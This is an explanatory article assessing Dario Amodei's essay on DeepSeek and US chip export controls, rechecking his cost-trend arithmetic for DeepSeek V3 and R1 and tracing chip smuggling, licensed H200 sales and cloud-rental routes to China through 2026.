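# Dario Amodei's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls": its claims about AI costs, computing power and 2026–2027, and how they have held up

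## What does the essay argue, and what prompted it?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025. Nine days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI model that rivalled leading American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the price. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made US limits on selling advanced chips to China more important, while many commentators had concluded that the limits had failed. He had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic's Claude models compete with DeepSeek's.

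### DeepSeek's two releases

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, then the most advanced AI chips from the American designer Nvidia, and only four other Chinese companies owned that many, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

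In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model that its researchers describe in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. This design, a "mixture of experts", saves computing power by sending each token to only a few specialised parts of the network. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, used 14.8 trillion tokens and took under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

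The famous price of $5.576 million comes from a calculation in the same document, which multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours of training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The researchers add that this covers only the official training of V3, not their earlier research and experiments. On their benchmarks, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team started from the pretrained V3 and added reinforcement learning, training that rewards correct answers. The first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program checked the results, and training pushed the model towards the attempts that scored above their group's average. The team gave R1-Zero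 no human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 itself with further rounds of worked examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published both V3 and R1 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

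By 27 January DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US history (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*). Broadcom also fell over 19%, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, fell nearly 8% (Fortune, 2025).

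The sell-off came with a claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. The $6 million is the figure for V3, rounded up, although R1 was the model that had caught the public's attention. CSIS reports that commentators in both the US and China took DeepSeek's efficiency as evidence that the chip controls had failed to restrain China, and that strong AI did not need huge numbers of the best American chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, went further, suggesting that the controls might even be speeding China up because its engineers were learning to do more with limited computing resources.

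### The chip controls up to January 2025

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. The US government usually refuses licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, announced the first big round for AI on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The new rules restricted China's access to both the chips and the equipment it would need to make its own. The ban covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model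 on thousands of chips working together.

Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, exceeded both limits, so Chinese companies could never buy it legally. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with similar processing power but a slower interconnect. TechPowerUp (2023), a hardware news site, gave the interconnect speed as 300 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the standard H100 card. The think tank CSIS found that US officials had expected a new chip for China to take years to design and had not realised how quickly Nvidia could modify its existing chips. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government closed the loophole ten months later, and in the meantime Nvidia sold China an enormous number of these chips.

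The Bureau fixed this on 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rule dropped the interconnect test, so a slower connection no longer made a chip legal. It added a test of performance density, meaning processing power divided by the area of the chip. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Chinese companies might otherwise have bought weaker chips in larger numbers, and a density test covers modern chips of moderate power while exempting old ones. The rule made it illegal to sell the H800 to China. It also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, to make purchases through third parties harder.

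Nvidia then designed the H20, which the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis described as right at the edge of the new limits on performance and density. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that the H200, a later relative of the H100, is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Amodei describes the H20 as less efficient for training models but more efficient for sampling, which means generating answers with a finished model. Nvidia could still sell it to China when he wrote, but the US government later required a licence. The H100, H800 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips.

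Three more rounds came in the last weeks of the Biden administration:

- On 2 December 2024, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* brought in controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and on 24 types of chip-making equipment. The Bureau also added 140 entities, among them Chinese chip factories and toolmakers, to its list of restricted buyers.
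- On 13 January 2025, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* set limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import, with exceptions for close allies. It also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had 120 days to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted, so this framework did not yet bind them when Amodei's essay appeared.
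- On 15 January 2025, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* made contract chip manufacturers responsible for checking that they were not producing restricted chips for Chinese customers.

### Amodei's earlier case for controls

Much of the essay rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more data and computing power (compute). Amodei helped to establish this idea. Willison (2025) describes him as a former development lead for GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and an author of the original 2020 paper on scaling laws. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic with colleagues from OpenAI.

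Amodei had also argued for tighter chip controls before R1 was released. On 6 January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, US deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* titled "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage". They predicted that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. They warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They proposed that the incoming administration supply data centres in such countries only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts.

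Sceptics had objected that foreign buyers would switch to Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's Ascend series, China's best, was substantially less capable than Nvidia's leading chip, and that China seemed to be struggling to make enough even for itself. They thought China would probably need years, if not decades, to catch up because of the existing controls on chip-making equipment.

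### The argument in six steps

DeepSeek's releases raised doubts about this case. If a Chinese company could match American models on a small budget, chips might not be the bottleneck that Amodei and Pottinger had described. Amodei responds with an argument that starts with the economics of training and ends with the balance of power between states.

1. Falling costs lead companies to spend more on training. Amodei illustrates scaling laws with made-up figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding what he calls compute multipliers, improvements that give the same result for less compute. With a 2x multiplier, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. A company could pocket the difference. Amodei holds that companies typically spend it on a smarter model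 instead, because greater intelligence is worth so much to them. On this view DeepSeek's efficiency gains will go into training runs that still cost billions, in the US as well as in China.

2. DeepSeek's costs were on trend. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and he places V3 on that line at best. He credits its engineers with genuine innovations, but he rejects the comparison of $6 million with billions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he discloses, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. R1 interests him less than V3. In his view it essentially replicates o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small outlay still brought large gains, and for a short time several companies could produce a good model of this kind. The novelty for Amodei was that a Chinese company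 had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

3. Powerful AI will need millions of chips and will most likely arrive in 2026–2027. By powerful AI Amodei means systems smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. His image for it is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to cost tens of billions of dollars at least. Since his forecast already assumed a steady fall in costs, a Chinese model that fits the trend gives him no reason to revise it.

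4. US companies will have those chips. Amodei treats this as certain, and for more than one company. The open question for him is whether China will have them too.

5. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips. Amodei does not expect China's own chips to compete any time soon, and here he quotes the piece with Pottinger. Nor does he think that smuggling could fill the gap. Traders can hide $1 billion of business, he argues, but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. He reads DeepSeek's reported stock of about 50,000 Hopper chips in the same way. By those reports it mixes H100s, which someone must have smuggled, with H800s that probably shipped before the 2023 ban and H20s that were still legal. If the controls did not work, he reasons, DeepSeek would likely own nothing but H100s. He wants the H20 banned as well. He also denies that scarcity drove DeepSeek's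 inventiveness, since the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

6. The controls therefore largely decide between two worlds. In a bipolar world both the US and China have powerful AI. Amodei fears that China could then direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead in everything. In a unipolar world only the US and its allies have such systems. That lead might be temporary, but AI can eventually help to build better AI, so Amodei sees a chance that the leaders could make it last.

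Amodei does not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. They seem to him "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", and his concern is the authoritarian government they answer to. He leaves aside whether DeepSeek threatens companies like Anthropic, though he calls many claims that it threatens American leadership greatly overstated.

Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of Western ones, a practice called distillation, and he accepts the company's description of its training for the sake of argument. In a footnote, he addresses the worry that a unipolar world would shut China out of AI's benefits. He writes that everyone should share in the gains that powerful AI brings to science, medicine and quality of life, and that the export controls are meant to keep authoritarian states from military dominance.

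## Was DeepSeek's low cost on the expected trend?

Amodei's forecast depends on V3's cost fitting the existing trend of falling training costs. If V3 had cost far less than that trend predicted, powerful AI might need far fewer chips than he supposes. He argues that V3 was on trend using a short calculation with three inputs: the yearly fall in training costs, the time between V3 and the American models, and the difference in quality.

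### The three dynamics

Amodei's made-up figures for the scaling curve follow a simple formula, in which each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks that a model solves:

share solved (%) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(training cost in $ millions)

In practice, Amodei suggests, another factor of ten may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's.

Compute multipliers shift the curve, and Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and once in a while one of about 10x. Four 1.2x improvements would roughly double efficiency if they compounded perfectly, but they partly overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several well-known improvements to language models separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7x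 saving, but the combined saving was 7.9x.

Suppose a company with $100 million finds multipliers worth 4x in one year. It can build last year's 60% model for $25 million, or spend the full $100 million again and, by the formula, get a model that solves 72%. Amodei expects companies to choose the better model every time.

The record mostly fits Amodei's claim that companies spend their efficiency savings on training better models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become roughly 2–6 times more efficient a year. Compute would not have grown that much if companies had kept the savings. Cheaper chips explain only a little of the growth. If hardware gives 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, spending still rose almost fourfold a year. However, the research group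 Epoch AI observes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

The third dynamic is a change in what companies scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they added the reinforcement learning stage that produces reasoning models, and at first they spent very little on it. Amodei writes that increasing spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to increase it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

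### How fast do training costs fall?

Amodei starts from an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year, which he takes from a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that rate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, but only for image classifiers. They measured how much computation newer networks needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, at labelling photographs. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.68x a year.

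The same paper also reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less computation to match a machine translation system from three years earlier, a gain of almost 4x a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had only a few data points and could not tell how far such rates would generalise.

For language models, the usual reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they analysed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to a 2.8x reduction per year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x.

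Amodei calls his 4x figure a guess. He notes that the 1.68x leaves out hardware and efficiency, so his figure presumably includes them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3x a year and the improvement in hardware per dollar at about 1.3x. Multiplying these gives 3.9x, so his guess was reasonable for January 2025.

Later estimates have spread out:

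- *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at what it costs to run models. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it arrived at about 3x a year.
- Epoch AI's review found published estimates for pretraining whose error bars stretch from 1.1x to 300x. Its writer's best guess for all training is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counts only models that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any before them. DeepSeek was catching up in this sense too.

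The estimates vary so widely because the evidence is poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to measure progress over several years. Many studies also assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at a given date. According to Epoch AI, correcting for that assumption could make the rate estimated in one of its own papers up to nine times slower.

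Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that a better design can save more compute at larger scales. They trained small modern Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, and compared how both improved with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. A company with little compute therefore gets much less from the same idea. Ho and colleagues had considered such effects in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and judged them negligible.

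The experiments imply an overall gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year, when extrapolated to the typical training compute of notable models in 2023. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The measured rate therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant 2x advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

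*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the experiments were tiny and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. It thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. If efficiency improved 10x a year, V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, OpenAI's model from almost six years earlier. The differences between their algorithms hardly seem large enough to explain that gap.

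The trend is therefore an unreliable standard for judging V3. The historical average comes mostly from the arrival of Transformers, so it may not apply to the period of less than a year between V3 and its American rivals.

### Reworking the calculation

Amodei reasons that if costs fall 4x a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost 3–4 times less by January 2025. He says V3 was worse than those models by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that half their compute would have been enough to reach V3's quality. Multiplying 4 by 2, he concludes that a model like V3 should cost 8 times less than the American models of a year earlier.

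Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, for example, the trend would put V3 at $3.75 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, which is 5.4 times less than Sonnet's cost but more than the trend implies. On these numbers, his verdict of "on-trend at best and probably not even that" holds.

However, the 8x assumes a full year, and a few lines earlier Amodei puts V3 close to the performance of US models 7–10 months older. If costs fall 4x a year, they fall 2.2–3.2x over that time. With the 2x for quality, V3 should have been about 4.5–6.3 times cheaper than Sonnet, or $4.7–6.7 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is in the middle of that range.

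The table repeats the calculation for other rates, using the same $30 million and 2x quality gap. V3 beat the trend wherever the predicted cost is above $5.6 million.

| Yearly fall in cost | Predicted cost after 7 months | After 10 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x (Hernandez and Brown) | $11.1M | $9.7M | $8.9M |
| 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues) | $9.7M | $8.1M | $7.1M |
| 3x (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded) | $7.9M | $6.0M | $5.0M |
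| 4x (Amodei) | $6.7M | $4.7M | $3.8M |
| 10x (Epoch AI) | $3.9M | $2.2M | $1.5M |

V3 was ahead of the trend if costs were falling by less than about 3.3x a year, assuming a 10-month gap, or less than about 5.5x a year, assuming a 7-month gap. The first three rates leave out cheaper hardware. Adding 1.3x a year for it would raise the 3x row almost to Amodei's 4x, but the 2.1x row only to 2.7x, which is still too slow at either gap to support his conclusion that V3 was on trend.

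The 2x quality gap matters as much as the rate, but Amodei assumed it, introducing it with "let's say" and calling it generous to DeepSeek. Published scores don't settle the size of the gap. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the October 2024 version of Sonnet solved 50.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and V3 solved 42.0%, which supports Amodei's remark that Sonnet was better at practical coding. Sonnet also led on graduate-level science questions, by 65.0% to 59.1%. But V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, against 16.0% for Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Converting these mixed results into a single factor on a scaling curve requires deciding which tasks count most.

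If the models were equally good overall, Amodei's 4x rate would predict a cost of $9.4–13.4 million over 7–10 months, and V3 would have beaten the trend by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. If the quality gap was 3x, the prediction drops to $3.1–4.5 million and his verdict holds. Sonnet's cost is just as uncertain. With his own rate and quality gap, "on trend at best" holds only if Sonnet cost less than $25 million, assuming the models were 7 months apart, or less than $35 million, assuming 10 months. His figure of "a few $10M's" could be above or below either limit.

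DeepSeek may also have saved money through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs and has little to do with better algorithms. Amodei left this possibility out of his calculation. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, says that some of DeepSeek's training data seems to have come from OpenAI's models. Distillation can cut costs drastically. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute.

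The calculation therefore doesn't support Amodei's claim that V3 was "on trend at best". It does support a weaker claim, which is enough for most of his argument, that V3 beats the trend by no more than a factor of two anywhere in the table. A factor of two is far less than the ratio of hundreds implied by comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions spent by US companies.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

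That story also compared two different kinds of cost. The $5.6 million is a final-run cost, which covers only the chip-hours of the run that produced V3, at an assumed rent of $2 each. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million hours, and later stages took the rest, according to DeepSeek's report, as quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it didn't actually pay this rent. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

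The $5.6 million leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, as well as the earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues compare treating it as the full cost to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. It also excludes the work on one of DeepSeek's important innovations, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text, which took a team several months to develop. Patel and colleagues add that Anthropic wouldn't have had to raise billions if the tens of millions for Sonnet had been its only expense. Amodei also distinguishes the cost of training one model from a company's total spending. But he doesn't say how Anthropic calculated Sonnet's cost, so even the comparison between the two final runs may mix different accounting methods.

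Amodei argues that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of the major US AI companies. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he values at around $1 billion, and he guesses that this was within a factor of 2–3 of what those companies had. He also corrects his earlier statements in interviews that the chips were all H100s.

The number comes from SemiAnalysis. Two days after the essay, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. They estimated that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report, gives a total of 60,000 chips, which would match 50,000 Hoppers plus the 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer had bought.

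DeepSeek's own papers document far fewer chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 4% of the supposed total. Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 H100s. The H100s matter most for the question of smuggling, which the next section covers.

Even if the count is right, it overstates what DeepSeek had for research. Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, that the chips were spread across several locations, and that the two companies also used them for trading and serving customers. The fleet makes it very likely that DeepSeek spent far more than $6 million on AI, but it is weaker evidence that the company spent nearly as much as its American rivals.

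### Was R1 cheap once V3 existed?

Amodei guessed that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". DeepSeek had published no figure at that point. Patel and colleagues inferred from this silence that R1 had needed a lot of compute, and that DeepSeek was withholding the amount because it would reveal how many chips the company owned.

DeepSeek gave its answer in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper. The first version, from January, CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* points out, had no cost estimate. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* breaks the total down, again at $2 per chip-hour:

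| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours are consistent with the rest of the paper, which describes 512 chips running for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 is about 5% of V3's final-run cost.

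Like the $5.6 million, this figure covers only the successful runs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek first experimented with a smaller model on A100s. The table doesn't list the cost of that work or of the people who checked the training examples. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only about half that of V3, so Amodei guessed right. The reported figure also falls within the $0.1–1 million range in which he had said huge gains were available.

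He was also largely right that R1 matched o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME problems, against 79.2% for o1, and the two were nearly level on SWE-bench Verified. o1 did clearly better on factual recall and one of the coding tests. Amodei's claim that the two models were "at similar scale" is harder to check because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

One objection is that the essay never mentions R1-Zero. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* found this strange and called R1-Zero arguably DeepSeek's most important development. The commenter quoted the team behind the ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, as saying that "R1-Zero is significantly more important than R1." The commenter then asked whether the big companies already knew the method or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down.

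R1-Zero is important because it learned to reason without worked solutions to copy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they suspected human examples would limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. It beat the finished R1 on some tests, scoring 75.8% against 71.5% on graduate-level science questions and 88.1% against 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. It was much worse than R1 at following instructions, and its weakness in broader areas such as writing was one reason DeepSeek then built R1.

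The objection weakens Amodei's judgement that R1 was far less interesting than V3. If a model can learn to reason without human solutions, companies need to collect far fewer of them, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer. Amodei may have known that American companies were already training models this way, but he doesn't say so in the essay. The objection doesn't affect his argument about cost, since R1-Zero used only $202,000 of compute.

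Amodei saw cheap reasoning models as a passing phase. He calls early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could make a good reasoning model as long as they started from a strong pretrained one. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more on reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues similarly expected that rivals would need longer to catch up with the leader once companies learned to scale the new method. The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026, covered in a later section, is a test of that prediction.

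## How many chips would powerful AI need, and can China be kept from getting them?

V3's cost gives little reason to doubt that companies will keep spending more on training. But Amodei's case for chip controls also depends on how many chips powerful AI will take. He writes that it "will require millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)", but he shows no calculation. Export rules could not help if 50,000 chips were enough, because China would already have them, but they could decide the outcome if several million are needed.

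### Where the estimate could come from

The estimate's chip count and cost are consistent. Amodei values DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

Amodei doesn't say whether the millions of chips are for one training run or for all of a company's work. Training a model on a million Hopper chips for 90 days would take 2.16 billion chip-hours, about 775 times as many as V3 took. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run would cost $4.3 billion, which fits Amodei's expectation that single models will cost several billion dollars. The tens of billions would then be the price of all the company's chips, which it also uses for experiments and for serving customers.

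A simple projection gives a similar number. Amodei writes that xAI's Colossus, one of the largest clusters at the time, had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would be 100,000 to 150,000. If a cluster like Colossus grew fivefold a year, as the largest training runs have, it would reach the equivalent of 2.5–3.75 million Hopper chips after two years, in early 2027. This projects what the richest companies will be able to buy. It doesn't show that powerful AI needs that many chips, and better algorithms could lower the requirement.

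Amodei's prediction that several US companies would have the chips has held up better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million AI chips running by the end of the year. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's TPU chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. Amazon said the same month that its Project Rainier cluster for Anthropic had almost 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, each with about two thirds of an H100's processing power. These were the companies' own figures, and some were plans. The OpenAI and Anthropic totals also cover whole fleets, so they don't show that anyone had trained a single model on a million chips.

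### Smuggling

Amodei argues that the controls were working, since DeepSeek had a mix of chips and not just H100s. According to SemiAnalysis' count, reported by CSIS, only a fifth of the chips were H100s and three fifths were H20s.

The H800s don't support this argument. CSIS cites reporting that the H800 performed so similarly to the H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell the H800 legally. DeepSeek could have ended up with thousands of H800s even if nobody had enforced the ban on H100s. The H20s are better evidence because they are much weaker, and DeepSeek would presumably have preferred stronger chips for training. But the H20 is good at generating answers, so DeepSeek may have wanted some anyway.

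The chip count is also uncertain. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with a slow interconnect, which suggests that it did train on H800s. CSIS agrees, but adds that DeepSeek could still own H100s and would have a reason to hide them.

Amodei also argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $10 billion. US prosecutors have since brought charges over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Supermicro. This fits his claim fairly well, since the alleged scheme was larger than the first amount, though only a quarter of the second, and the authorities found it. But court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover, so the total could be considerably higher.

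### Legal sales to China

Smuggling became a smaller worry once the US government started to allow sales of better chips. The government had initially done what Amodei asked. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, which stopped sales to China. But in July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

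On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy Nvidia's far stronger H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made the change formal. Under the new rule, officials decide on licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

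On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies and that the Bureau had approved more than 879,000. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals, all granted by 11 May, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent's 150,000 is three times the number of Hopper chips DeepSeek reportedly had. The US Defense Department says Tencent and Alibaba have ties to the Chinese military.

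Few of these chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

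US caution doesn't seem to be the main reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, cites three people who say Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of the sources said he sometimes did so over other departments' objections. She adds that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was holding back its own approvals. The Bureau defends its record by pointing to the extra security conditions in the January rule. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China.

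Amodei called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. That claim looks weaker after 2026, when the US licensed almost a million and Beijing's reluctance helped to keep them out. But the US can't rely on that reluctance, because Beijing could change its mind at any time.

Members of Congress also complained about how the Bureau enforced the remaining rules. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said the Bureau had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The Republican Bill Huizenga attacked guidance about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. He said they had obtained chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation after Hopper, through smuggling or loopholes, and that the guidance let them keep those chips. Kessler answered that companies without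 a licence should report the violation themselves (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country by renting time on them, without importing any. Amodei doesn't mention this possibility in his essay. The US had long allowed it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the policy to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau concluded that the export rules did not cover cloud computing, a view it confirmed in 2014.

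The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed, based in Singapore. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and mentions reports that some of the chips may have gone to China itself.

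That is more than the $10 billion that Amodei thought traders would struggle to hide. But the renting was legal, so nobody had to hide it, and his argument about scale applies only to illegal trade. He and Pottinger had warned about a similar problem, Chinese shell companies.

Physically moving the chips to China would have been illegal, and the Commerce Department had already opened an investigation into that possibility in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department's public statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

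The table converts these amounts into chip counts at Amodei's implied price of $20,000 a chip. The counts for Supermicro and Megaspeed are upper limits, because newer chips cost more and a server's price covers more than its chips.

| Route | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported Hopper fleet | 50,000 | $1 billion |
| Alleged Supermicro diversion | up to 125,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia | up to 600,000 | $12 billion |
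| H200-class chips approved for China | 879,868 | $17.6 billion |
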